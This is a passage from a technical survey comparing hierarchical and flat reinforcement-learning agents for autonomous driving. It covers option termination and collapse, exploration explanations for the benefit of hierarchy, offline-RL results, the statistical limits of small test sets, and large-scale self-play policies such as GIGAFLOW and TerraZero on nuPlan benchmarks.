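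Designers may also set a time limit on an option. *WiseMove* (2019), a framework for training driving agents, ends an option when the manoeuvre is complete, when the car breaks a formally written traffic rule, when it crashes, or when time runs out. The time limit is hard to choose. *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a short deadline can make an agent prefer a sharp, unsafe lane change to a smooth one. On the S-shaped path, shortening a lane change from five seconds to two raises the peak sideways acceleration from 0.8 m/s² to 5 m/s².

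An agent that interrupts its options too readily switches rapidly between them. Suppose errors in the value estimates make the agent prefer another option at 2 per cent of steps, at random. At ten steps a second, only 36 per cent of its five-second lane changes would run to the end. In the multi-agent tasks, each agent tells the others which option it is following, and frequent switching makes that information less useful to them, just as other drivers learn less from an indicator that keeps going on and off.

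*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot control, lists two standard remedies. Hysteresis lets the agent switch only if the new choice is better by a clear margin, and a minimum dwell time makes it keep each choice for a set period. Both can bring back the original problem. In the braking example, a two-second dwell time would leave a gap of one metre, so safety-based termination has to override the dwell time.

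### Situations that no listed manoeuvre fits

An agent that chooses from a list of actions can fail even if it always makes the best choice, because the list may not include the action it needs. Abdelhamid and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving urgent lane changes out of their tests. The usual remedy is to add an emergency option, such as De Cooman and Suykens's, which brakes without changing lane.

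Braking is often enough, but a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 120 km/h needs 93 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle appears 60 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 71 km/h. Swerving 2 metres in the 1.8 seconds available would need a peak sideways acceleration of about 3.6 m/s², which a dry road allows. The designer could add a swerve to the list of manoeuvres, but would then have to train or write it and teach the upper level when to use it.

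A list can divide the task badly even if it contains everything the agent needs. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a maze of four rooms. In one version, options could end only at the doorways and the goal, which the researchers had picked; in the other, the agent learned where to end them. The hand-picked version took about 350,000 steps to learn, against 164,000, and its paths averaged 43.4 moves, against 32.4. Johnson and Weitzenfeld explain that their agent explores mainly by trying different options, and the fixed end points gave it fewer chances to switch. The exact ratio is uncertain because they ran each version only five times, but the results show that places that look natural to a designer can be poor places to make decisions.

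### Commands that the lower level cannot carry out

The upper level can misjudge what the lower level will do after the controller or road surface changes, or because the two levels were trained separately and are poorly matched. Whichever level is responsible, an outside observer sees the same result, a car that fails to reach its target.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows how to test which level of a layered agent is causing failures. Its agent plans how to push a T-shaped block in simulation. An upper level sets intermediate targets and a fixed lower level tries to reach them. The researchers replaced the upper level's targets with the states that actually came next in recorded runs. The agent then succeeded in 73.3 per cent of attempts, so the lower level could often succeed when given good targets, and the researchers concluded that poor targets were the main cause of failure. A driving team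 could run the same test by giving its low-level controller targets from recorded human lane changes.

Conversely, the lower level can safely carry out a command that it should never have received. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this in highway-env by injecting faulty high-level commands. Conventional safety checks on the vehicle's movements did not detect them, because a car can drive safely and still make its goal unreachable, for example by staying in the left lane too long to take its exit. The proposed monitor predicts where a command would lead and rejects it before execution if the result would be unsafe or make the mission impossible. This raised the success rate under random faults, but the agent also needed a good fallback after rejecting a command.

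*Physical AI* also recommends that the lower level accept a target from the upper level only if it lies within limits that engineers have verified, and otherwise change or reject it and report the reason. Without that report, the upper level could send the same impossible command again. The overview also warns against adding the commands of two levels that disagree. If one level steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the sum can take the car straight into it. A rule that gives one level priority avoids this.

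### Options that collapse during training

Agents that learn their own options, such as option-critic agents, can become flat policies with unnecessary parts. Their options may shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may grow until it covers the whole task.

Johnson and Weitzenfeld produced both kinds of collapse in their maze by changing only the bonus that option-critic receives for continuing an option. They tried eleven values and averaged five runs for each. The table shows five of those values.

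| Bonus for continuing | Average option length (steps) | Training steps to converge | Shortest path (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 500,579 | 50.4 |
| 0.10 | 33.4 | 500,335 | 41.8 |

Options lasted one step without a bonus. With a bonus of 0.08, one option covered nearly the whole path, and training had not converged when it reached its limit of about 500,000 steps. The usable range of bonuses is narrow, and a designer has to find it again for each task.

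The agent whose options had collapsed to one step learned fastest, and its paths were about as short as any, so longer options brought no visible benefit in this maze. Another experiment suggests the opposite: an agent forced to choose again at every step needed about 173,000 steps, compared with 118,000 for the standard agent. But apparently the same standard agent took between 113,000 and 175,000 steps across the four experiments, so gaps of this size are weak evidence. The slowdown at high bonuses is much larger than that variation.

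Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, prove that options shrink because of the training objective. If the same value estimates decide when an option ends and which option comes next, the learned rule ends every option at every step. If the upper level explores and the ending rule does not, the rule can block exploration by continuing the current option when the upper level would switch to another. In the worst case, the agent keeps choosing badly for as long as it runs.

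Liu and Jing checked their argument in the four-room grid by comparing ordinary option-critic with a version that had to choose again at every step. With one option, both versions needed 963 steps on average to reach the goal. With eight options, the ordinary version needed 117 steps and the version that chose at every step needed 123, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than lasting decisions. Liu and Jing consider a penalty for switching options only a stopgap, because it keeps options running without removing the incentive to end them. Their proof applies to options whose endings the agent learns from the task's reward. Options with hand-written endings, which most driving agents use, do not shrink in this way.

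### A weak skill limits the whole agent

In Liu and Jing's experiments, extra options made up for broken ones. With option-critic's standard settings and four possible moves, an estimated advantage of 0.008 raises a move's probability from 25 to 71 per cent in one update, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to 99.9 per cent. The option then almost never tries the other moves, so it can't learn that its first choice was wrong.

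In one set of tests, a typical option had settled on a wrong move in about 59 per cent of positions, whether the agent had one option or eight. With eight, all of them were wrong in only 4 per cent of positions, so the upper level usually had a working option available. But in 43 per cent of positions it picked a broken option even though a working one existed.

Improving the lower level's exploration worked better than adding options. Liu and Jing made the options take a random move 10 per cent of the time during the second half of training, then tested them without the random moves. With this change, an agent with one option needed 55 steps instead of 307, while an agent with eight options needed 60 instead of 56. In a version of the task with a fixed penalty per move, agents that had explored properly from the start got worse as options were added, from 37 steps with one option to 85 with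 eight. With more options, each one received less training, and the upper level had more of them to distinguish.

A driving agent's overall score can hide a weak skill in the same way, because the upper level learns to avoid that skill. In the earlier example of the car stuck behind a truck, changing lanes was worth 0.28 more than following. If a crash reduces the return by 20 points, discounted to the moment of the decision, a lane-change skill that crashes more than 1.4 per cent of the time is not worth using. The upper level would then always follow trucks, which is the better choice given the skill it has. Engineers can find the fault only by testing the lane change separately, in situations where the upper level would not choose it. In *Mind the Gap*, too, the agent failed in about 27 per cent of attempts even with the recorded targets, so better planning alone may not remove those failures.

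### How flat agents fail in the same situations

A flat agent makes no long-lasting choices that could turn out badly, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of maneuvers. Its weaknesses mostly come from having nothing that links one command to the next.

| Situation | Hierarchical agent | Flat agent |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes during a lane change | may carry on until the next decision | can brake at the next step |
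| An obstacle requires an unlisted swerve | can only brake | can swerve, if training has taught it to |
| Two courses are almost equally good | may keep switching between them | may choose a bad compromise |
| The lane ahead is clear | holds its lane, given a sound controller | may steer when it doesn't need to |
| Early lane changes end in crashes | the upper level avoids the skill | stops changing lanes and so stops practising |

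The flat PPO agent of Jin and colleagues steered by 0.086 radians on average, about five degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.184. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres at that agent's average speed, five degrees of steering gives a sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s², three times the peak of a five-second lane change. Their full hierarchical agent averaged 0.013 radians, which gives about 0.8 m/s² at its higher speed. The reward penalised steering at 0.5 per radian, so the flat agent's average steering lost it only 0.04 per step, compared with 10 for a crash. A larger penalty might have reduced the steering. But smoothing may not be enough, since De Cooman and Suykens's flat agent still changed lanes irregularly with smoothing.

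Passive following is the other typical failure. On recorded motorway traffic, Jin and colleagues' flat agent changed lanes 0.68 times per episode, while the six hierarchical designs and the single-agent design in the same test changed lanes between 5.6 and 7.4 times. Flat agents are likely to become passive when lane changes often end in crashes early in training, but not all of them do. De Cooman and Suykens' flat agent outperformed the cautious IDM and MOBIL driver at every traffic density. A hierarchical agent can become equally passive if its lane-change skill is poor, but engineers can then train that skill separately with its own reward, as Duan and colleagues did. A flat policy has no separate skill to retrain, so they would have to change its reward or training traffic and check that the rest of its driving has not become worse.

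## What accounts for the gap between hierarchical and flat agents

Flat driving agents often get stuck behind slow traffic, although a flat policy can represent overtaking. In a Markov decision process, the best command depends only on the current state, not on which manoeuvre the car began three seconds ago. A flat policy that always issues the command with the highest true action value therefore does at least as well as any other policy, including one that commits to manoeuvres. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, start from this result and ask why hierarchical agents still outperform flat ones so often. If both could in principle drive equally well, the hierarchical agent must be learning more from its experience, gathering better experience, or using information that the flat one lacks.

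### Hidden intentions and memory

Driving breaks the Markov assumption because other drivers' intentions are hidden, even in simulation. In the simulator of De Cooman and Suykens, every other car has its own target speed and follows one of two sets of rules. The observations they list for the agent include the distances and relative speeds of nearby cars, but not their target speeds or rules. If a car approaches in the left lane at 30 m/s, the agent can't tell from a single observation whether it will hold that speed or accelerate to 35.

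A running option can act as a memory. Suppose a driver in the left lane slows down to let the ego vehicle in, and the agent starts to change lanes. Two seconds later, that driver is back at a steady speed and looks like any other car at that distance. A flat policy that sees only current positions and speeds might now turn back, while a hierarchical agent is still carrying out the decision it made when the other car slowed down. The lower level of Jin and colleagues' agent has this kind of memory because its input includes a target that the upper level chose up to a second earlier, which their flat PPO agent does not receive.

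A flat agent can also have memory, for example if its input includes the last few observations. Hidden intentions can therefore explain a gap only if the flat agent has no memory.

### Four explanations tested on a simulated robot

Nachum had helped develop the relabelling method described earlier for simulated four-legged robots, on tasks where flat agents failed. The 2019 paper investigates why they failed. Of its four tasks, one requires the robot to walk around a U-shaped corridor, one to push a block out of the way to reach its target, and two to push a small block to a given place. The upper level gave a new instruction every ten steps, and each agent trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents with the same learning algorithm (TD3) made almost no progress.

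Nachum and colleagues tested four proposed advantages of hierarchy.

| Proposed advantage | In the overtaking example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over several steps at once | the reward for a clear road reaches the decision to pull out sooner | helps, but flat agents can get the same benefit from multistep rewards |
| Exploring with choices that last | a random choice lasts long enough to reach the next lane | helps, and helps flat agents too |
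| Learning about meaningful choices | "left lane" predicts later rewards better than a steering angle does | negligible |
| Exploring with meaningful choices | the agent tries out lanes instead of steering angles | helps, and helps flat agents too |

A car can explore more effectively when each choice lasts longer. Suppose a flat agent explores by adding a random sideways speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If it draws a new value ten times a second, the values mostly cancel out, and after five seconds the car has typically moved 0.35 metres. It will practically never reach a lane centre 3.5 metres to the left. If it keeps each value for one second, the typical shift is 1.1 metres and about one attempt in 1,100 reaches the lane centre. If it keeps a single value for all five seconds, about one attempt in 12 does.

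The first experiment separately varied how many steps each of the upper level's training examples covered and how many steps the robot followed each instruction. The length of the training examples mattered only when they covered a single step, which was too short, chiefly in the corridor and in the task with the obstructing block. Following instructions for longer helped in three of the tasks. Even a robot that received a new instruction at every step made some progress, unlike the flat agents, so decision length could not explain the whole gap.

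The researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. Each collected its own experience, but 30 per cent of the shadow agent's training examples came from the hierarchical agent. When the shadow agent learned from rewards added up over three steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. This is evidence against the idea that hierarchical agents do well because meaningful choices are easier to learn about, since the shadow agent would then have done badly even with good data. A flat agent that learned from multistep rewards but collected all its own experience made almost no progress, so multistep rewards alone weren't enough.

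The last experiment used flat policies that copied only the hierarchical agent's style of exploration. One design had two policies, one that learned the task and one that learned to reach random points. The program gave the second policy control about a fifth of the time, for several steps in a row. The other design had five policies that all learned the task, and the program regularly picked one at random to act for a while. Each design matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. The two-policy design fell short on the harder block-pushing task, and the five-policy design fell short on the task with the obstructing block. Switching policies at every step was almost always worse than letting each one continue.

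These flat agents still had several separate networks. When Nachum and colleagues merged the networks into one with several outputs, performance consistently fell. Part of the benefit of hierarchy may therefore come from storing different skills in different networks. That fits the junction experiment of He and colleagues, in which the flat agent's single network may have lost earlier skills while learning new ones.

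Nachum and colleagues tested only a few hierarchical designs, all with a fixed interval between instructions. They did not test whether a hierarchical agent's skills transfer better to new tasks, and they think tasks with rarer rewards might need other kinds of exploration. Their robot moved through a world without other agents, where a random detour only wasted time. In traffic, a random lane change held for five seconds may end in a crash, so a flat driving agent would need a safety filter to explore this way.

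Later studies outside driving partly support the exploration explanation. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack. The upper level set the weights of several reward functions, which gave it a continuous range of behaviours to choose from. They conclude that the benefit of hierarchy came from increased exploration rather than long-term reasoning.

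*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports that flat agents got stuck in poor solutions on tasks where it is hard to tell which decisions led to a reward, even with extra rewards for useful intermediate behaviour. A hierarchical agent with only the task reward did no better. The best agent combined a hierarchy with useful rewards for each option. If the same holds for driving, rewarding a flat agent for successful lane changes, as Duan and colleagues rewarded their separate lane-change policies, might not close the gap.

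*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) compared a hierarchical agent with a flat one that had access to the same data and used the same network design as the hierarchical agent's upper level. The flat agent learned to imitate an expert's actions and predict the expert's instructions. It learned only the easier tasks, while the hierarchical agent also learned the harder ones. However, the hierarchical agent's lower level had already learned to follow written instructions, so even the upper level's early, random instructions probably produced sensible behaviour. This again suggests that the hierarchical agent explored better.

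### When the agent learns only from recordings

Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because hierarchical agents also do well when they can't explore. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as drone videos of a motorway. Zhou and Kao (2025) point out in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that HIQL, a leading hierarchical method, does much better than flat methods in this setting. HIQL also learns its values one step at a time, so multistep rewards can't be the reason either.

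Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve the problem for flat agents. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles with the arm, and getting a humanoid robot through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters (about 35 times the usual size), improved results on some tasks but did not master any of them.

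Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the tasks, which makes both values and commands harder to learn. One-step learning bases each value on an estimate of the next one, so errors accumulate. If every update added an error $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the value at the start of the 220-step overtaking maneuver would be wrong by $220\,\varepsilon$. Ten-step rewards would cut the chain to 22 updates and the error to $22\,\varepsilon$. Park and colleagues confirmed this accumulation in a simulated combination lock that requires between 256 and 4,096 correct choices in a row. The one-step learner's values were much less accurate than the 64-step learner's, although both seemed to fit their training targets about equally well.

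The second difficulty is that, even with perfect values, the policy network has to learn the best command for every combination of situation and distant goal, and this relationship becomes more complicated as the goal gets further away. A hierarchical policy divides it into two simpler relationships. The high level learns which nearby target suits the situation and distant goal, and the low level learns which command suits the situation and nearby target.

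The results support both explanations. Adding multistep rewards to a flat agent, with the same network and training objective, greatly improved its performance on many tasks. An agent that only imitates the recordings did better with two levels than with one on a different set of tasks. With the eight cubes, it was hard to score above zero without two levels. Only SHARSA, which combined both changes, made meaningful progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them. The tests used four random seeds and were idealised, with exact positions instead of camera images and no goals that required generalising far beyond the data.

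Zhou and Kao examined why commands for distant goals are hard to learn. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching its goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the goal is 20 steps away, the difference in value between moving one step closer and one step farther away is about 0.016. At 500 steps, the difference is about 0.00013, which is too small to detect if the network's estimates are off by a thousandth. A hierarchical agent avoids this problem by evaluating each command against a nearby target.

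To test this, they trained a flat policy with commands judged against nearby targets. In a large maze, it reached the goal in 55 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent for an ordinary flat method and 90 per cent for the hierarchical one. They traced the rest of the gap to the recordings. A recorded action is much more likely to be a good way to reach a point slightly later in the same recording than to reach a distant goal, so short-range training has more good examples.

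Their own method, SAW, first trains a policy for nearby targets only. A second policy, for distant goals, then learns to imitate the first, giving more weight to targets that bring it closer to its goal. Only the second policy controls the robot, so the final agent is flat. The table gives SAW's success rates in per cent on five of the 20 sets of recordings, averaged over eight random seeds, or four for the task with camera images.

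| Task | Best of five other flat methods | Hierarchical (HIQL) | Flat after staged training (SAW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, large maze | 24 | 49 | 46 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Robot arm with drawers, windows and buttons | 51 | 38 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, from camera images | 47 | 6 | 10 |

In the first three rows, both agents that trained with nearby targets did far better than the other flat methods, whether or not they also used those targets when controlling the robot. In the last row, both did badly because their value estimates diverged, and an older flat method that doesn't learn values step by step clearly did best. Zhou and Kao's method still needs a short-range policy during training, so their results show that an agent can act without a hierarchy after training, but not that it can learn without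 one. They did not test it with eight cubes, where Park and colleagues found two levels most necessary. With three cubes, no method in Zhou and Kao's comparison succeeded more than 4 per cent of the time from exact positions, or 21 per cent from camera images.

The giant humanoid maze can take up to 3,000 steps, compared with about 220 for the overtaking manoeuvre at ten commands a second. Park and colleagues found that standard flat methods generally worked well on shorter versions of the cube and button tasks. A single overtaking manoeuvre may therefore be short enough for a well-trained flat agent to handle, and hierarchy may help more on journeys with many decisions.

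### How fair the driving comparisons are

Driving studies rarely isolate hierarchy in this way, because their hierarchical and flat agents usually also differ in their controllers, safety filters or training. The table shows whether the two most fully described comparisons isolate it and gives examples from other studies.

| Same for both agents? | De Cooman and Suykens | Jin and colleagues | Other driving studies |
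|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | yes | no, only their full method has one | Abdelhamid: the flat agent lost part of the filter |
| Decision interval | no, every step against about 5 s for lane changes | 1 s and 0.1 s for the two levels, not given for flat PPO | Zhang: both decided at every step in the tests |
| Total training | yes, with no pre-trained networks | 2,000 episodes each | Chen: 4,150 iterations against 5,000 for the flat agent |
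| Effort spent on tuning | similar, with the same smoothing for the flat and hybrid agents | not described | Lu: the flat agent had to learn to steer |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 | Zhang: 5 |
| Test episodes | 10 per traffic condition | 100 | Duan: 20; Chen: 2,000 short approaches |

The most controlled comparison shows the smallest gap. De Cooman and Suykens gave all their agents the same motion controllers and braking criterion, and they performed about equally in traffic. The hierarchical agents still changed lanes more smoothly and consistently, because the designers had written comfort limits into the lane-change options.

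In Jin and colleagues' highway-env tests, their hierarchical agent without the risk check scored 85.0 points and flat PPO scored 68.2, a gap of 16.8. Their group's earlier agent, which chooses a lane, a distance and an acceleration at every step and leaves the steering to a formula, scored 81.4, so it closed nearly four-fifths of the gap without making any decision that lasted longer than a step. Much of this improvement probably came from choices that match the layout of the road and from not having to learn to steer, although the agent also uses a different learning algorithm from PPO. Lu and colleagues' three-level agent also beat a flat agent while choosing a new target at every step.

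Holding each manoeuvre for longer also seems to help, but less. Two of the other baselines choose from a list of manoeuvres and have a learned lower level. The main difference is that one makes both kinds of decision at the same rate, while the other chooses a manoeuvre only once a second. The one that chooses less often earned 5.7 points more and had about a third as many collisions.

The reward may also favour some methods. Jin and colleagues include a penalty for risk along the planned path, but flat PPO does not plan a path, and they do not explain how they applied the penalty to it. This problem matters less for the other measures, such as speed and steering.

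Counting all the training is especially important when the lower level learns first. *Developing Driving Strategies Efficiently* (2023) describes a simulated driving agent that chooses among skills learned without a task reward. Its policies performed better than the baseline methods and needed less training. This saving shrinks when the training used to learn the skills is counted, and disappears if that training exceeds the amount saved. Qiao and colleagues state that their method is more efficient partly because it can reuse trained sub-goal networks for similar tasks.

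Reusing skills is an advantage if there are enough tasks. Klissarov and colleagues suggest asking how long it takes for a hierarchy's benefits to outweigh the effort of discovering it. In the yellow-light experiment of Chen and colleagues, the hierarchical agent trained for 4,150 iterations, 4,000 of them on its two skills, and the flat agent trained for 5,000. For five similar tasks, the hierarchical agent would need 4,750 iterations and five flat agents would need 25,000. This assumes that each flat agent starts from scratch and that the skills work in all five tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

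Tuning can change a result about as much as design does. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares robots that place fruit by following written instructions. A flat system placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, a hierarchical system with carelessly chosen settings placed 9, and one with the best settings placed 12. The planner in these systems is a general vision-language model, and the figures are rough because there were only five trials. They still show how a carefully tuned hierarchy can appear better than it is when the flat system has been tuned less.

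### What 100 test episodes can show

Small tests are a particular problem for claims about safety. Suppose an agent drives 100 test episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate is $p$ per episode, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

An agent that crashes in 3 per cent of its episodes would finish the test without a crash about one time in 20. The crash-free result therefore rules out only crash rates above 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With many episodes, dividing 3 by the number of crash-free episodes gives nearly the same limit. The limit is 26 per cent after 10 crash-free episodes and 14 per cent after 20.

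Episodes in Jin and colleagues' tests last at most 100 seconds, so 100 episodes cover less than three hours of driving. Even if an agent never crashed in those episodes, its true rate could still be about one crash an hour.

Comparing two agents is harder still. If the plausible readings of Jin and colleagues' collision rates are right, flat PPO had about one crash and their full method about three. If both agents were equally dangerous, four crashes would still split at least that unevenly 10 times out of 16. The "trap" experiment of Zhang and colleagues gives clearer evidence, with seven accidents for the hierarchical agent and none for the flat one in 300 episodes each. If those agents were equally dangerous, the chance of all seven accidents falling to the hierarchical one would be only 1 in 128. But the hierarchical agent changed lanes and the flat one never did, so the result reflects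 the risk of overtaking more than the risk of hierarchy.

Reliably distinguishing a collision rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent takes roughly 800 episodes per agent, which highway-env can run quickly on an ordinary computer. Detecting differences in reward takes fewer episodes. Jin and colleagues' full method scored 89 against 68 for flat PPO, with standard deviations below 3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

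Training the same agent again with a different random seed can produce an agent that drives noticeably differently, so even 1,000 test episodes with one network do not make up for too few training runs. De Cooman and Suykens trained ten networks per design but ran their traffic tests on the best one, which they chose from the last third of training.

### Controls that driving studies mostly lack

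A hierarchy's advantage might come simply from making fewer decisions. A flat agent that repeats each command for several steps can test this. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) describes such a test outside driving. The hierarchical agent's options lasted only about two steps, and each step already repeated a command 4 times, so the agent might in effect have been repeating commands 8 times. Flat agents that repeated commands 8 or 12 times did significantly worse than the ordinary flat agent, probably because they could no longer make fine adjustments between decisions, whereas the lower level of a hierarchical agent can.

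The closest driving study is *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018), in which one learned policy makes decisions and fixed modules carry them out. Repeating a decision can go wrong because its meaning may change partway through. For example, an agent that repeats "change left" after the car has crossed the lane line may continue into a third lane. In the study, the agent instead makes one decision and then issues several empty commands while the lower modules carry it out. This keeps the benefit of fewer decisions but delays the agent's reaction to sudden events. The agent cannot serve as the missing flat control because its decisions direct a lower level over several steps, which makes it in effect hierarchical.

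None of the driving comparisons in the table separately tests the effect of adding multistep rewards to a flat agent. Such a test would be most informative for agents that learn one step at a time, such as De Cooman and Suykens's flat TD3 agent. Jin and colleagues' flat agent uses PPO, which normally learns from many steps of rewards already, so one-step learning probably doesn't explain why it drove so passively. Poor exploration is a more likely cause.

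Zhang and colleagues tested exploration by making their flat agent act at random more often, and it still almost never escaped the trap. However, this did not make each random action last longer, and the agent had to brake and then complete two lane changes to escape. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments, flat agents succeeded when they kept to one behaviour for several steps at a time. A flat driving agent could do the same during training by sometimes choosing a random lane and speed and trying to reach them for a few seconds.

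The shadow experiment would also work in the trap. The flat agent would collect most of its experience itself and take the rest from the hierarchical agent's successful escapes. It would need an algorithm that can learn from another agent's driving, such as DQN or TD3; PPO would not work. If the flat agent learned to escape, it had failed earlier because it had not explored enough to find the way out. If it still followed the slow car, the next step would be to raise its low discount factor.

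## Flat policies trained at very large scale

Small studies train flat agents only briefly. De Cooman and Suykens's flat policy settled after about 200,000 time steps. Since 2025, several companies have trained flat driving policies on hundreds of thousands to millions of times as many steps. These policies now outscore rule-based and layered planners on standard tests, which makes them the most serious challenge to the case for hierarchy.

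### GIGAFLOW: learning among copies of itself

In self-play, an agent learns by driving among copies of itself, so the surrounding traffic improves as the agent does. Apple's GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, places up to 150 road users on each simulated map, each with its own destination, and controls them all with one neural network. It randomizes each road user's size, vehicle dynamics and reward weights so that they don't all drive alike. The network receives all these settings for the vehicle it is controlling, but only the sizes of nearby vehicles, so it can't predict whether another car will drive cautiously or be willing to run a red light. Up to 5 per cent of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

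Every 0.3 seconds in training, the network picks one of twelve actions, which combine four values of forward jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) with three of sideways jerk. The resulting acceleration lasts until another command changes it. One sideways command of 4 m/s³ adds 1.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and if the network then commands no more sideways jerk, the car moves a full lane width in about two and a half seconds. A single command therefore works slightly like an option. The time step, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose with the help of an automated search over training settings, is also fairly long.

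The agent receives a reward for reaching waypoints and the final goal, and a small one for speed. The reward function penalises collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration or jerk, poor lane position, reversing, and crossing a stop line on red. It has no term for overtaking or merging.

A full training run covers more than a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion kilometres or 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs and costs less than $8,000, at the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres. The simulator is fast because it draws no images and treats vehicles as boxes on a map. The network learns with PPO, and the program discards the roughly 80 per cent of steps whose outcome the critic had already predicted well, which more than doubles the training speed.

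Skills appeared in stages. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and sometimes changed lanes, but could not merge across several lanes. They learned to merge at about 5 billion steps, and by 100 billion every car got through reliably.

### What nuPlan, NAVSIM and AlpaSim measure

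nuPlan starts each test from a recorded traffic situation and runs it in closed loop for 15 seconds. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, collisions, time to collision, comfort, and compliance with speed limits, driving direction and the edges of the road. In non-reactive mode the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and in reactive mode IDM drives most of the vehicles. The most widely used set of tests, val14, has 1,118 scenarios. A 22-second overtaking manoeuvre does not fit into one of them, so nuPlan says little about long chains of decisions. It also ignores red lights.

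NAVSIM simulates a planned path of a few seconds without letting the planner revise it. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), written by one of the groups that run the benchmark, explains why NAVSIM doesn't simply measure the distance from the human's path. If the human drove at 100 km/h, a planner that stays in its lane at 70 km/h averages 18.75 metres from the recorded path, while one that swerves 1.8 metres off the road averages 0.9 metres. A simplified NAVSIM score gives the slower driver 0.70 and the swerving one 0. A later version adds rendered views from displaced positions to test recovery from errors. Because NAVSIM simulates a single plan, it can't show whether an agent keeps switching between manoeuvres or holds one for too long.

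AlpaSim, the newest of the three, is a closed-loop simulator: each action moves the simulated car, and new camera images are rendered for the next decision. Its 2026 challenge tests policies on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries and penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. Each policy must fit into 16 GiB of GPU memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second.

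GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on nuPlan's val14 benchmark in reactive mode without training on any nuPlan data. PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scores about 92. GIGAFLOW had 15 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise, pedestrians who did not react, or other cars running red lights. The same policy also beat the previous best results on CARLA. CARLA routes take several minutes, so this result is better evidence of long-range ability than the val14 score.

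GIGAFLOW drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in its own simulator, where every road user was set to put safety first. This figure is not comparable with the roughly 829,000 kilometres that American drivers average per police-reported crash, because GIGAFLOW met only careful copies of itself. According to *SPACeR* (2025), a main obstacle to using self-play policies on real roads is that they diverge from human behaviour, since a policy that only maximises its reward may fail to coordinate with people.

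GIGAFLOW's result is difficult to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried its approach with several changes in PufferDrive, an openly available simulator, but the resulting models did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance.

### TerraZero: harder streets, a simpler network

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, moved self-play onto real street maps. Their simulator, built at the company Applied Intuition, takes only the road layout from recorded data and adds parked cars, crash sites, construction zones, jaywalkers and cars controlled by IDM or a planner like PDM-Closed. The policy has about 3.5 million parameters and picks a jerk command ten times a second.

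TerraZero's discount factor is 0.99 per step. In the overtaking example, that combination shrank the reward at the end of the manoeuvre to 11 per cent of its value. TerraZero still learned to drive well, probably because it receives small rewards for speed and lane position at every step and its training method adds up rewards over many steps.

The policy scored 94.19 on val14. Wu and colleagues also ran it on InterPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenes to create rare situations such as an accident site, a lane change in dense traffic, or overtaking with oncoming cars. Several planners with a layered design have been run on the same tests.

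| Planner | How it decides | val14, reactive | InterPlan, 80 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | formula for speed | 77.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | rules choose among simulated IDM-style paths | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | the same idea with more paths | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| HybridLLMPlanner | language model above PDM-Closed | not given | 53 |
| PPO | learned policy alone | not given | 42.1 |
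| PDM+PPO | learned policy combined with a rule-based planner | not given | 43.2 |
| TerraZero | flat learned policy | 94.2 | 70.9 |

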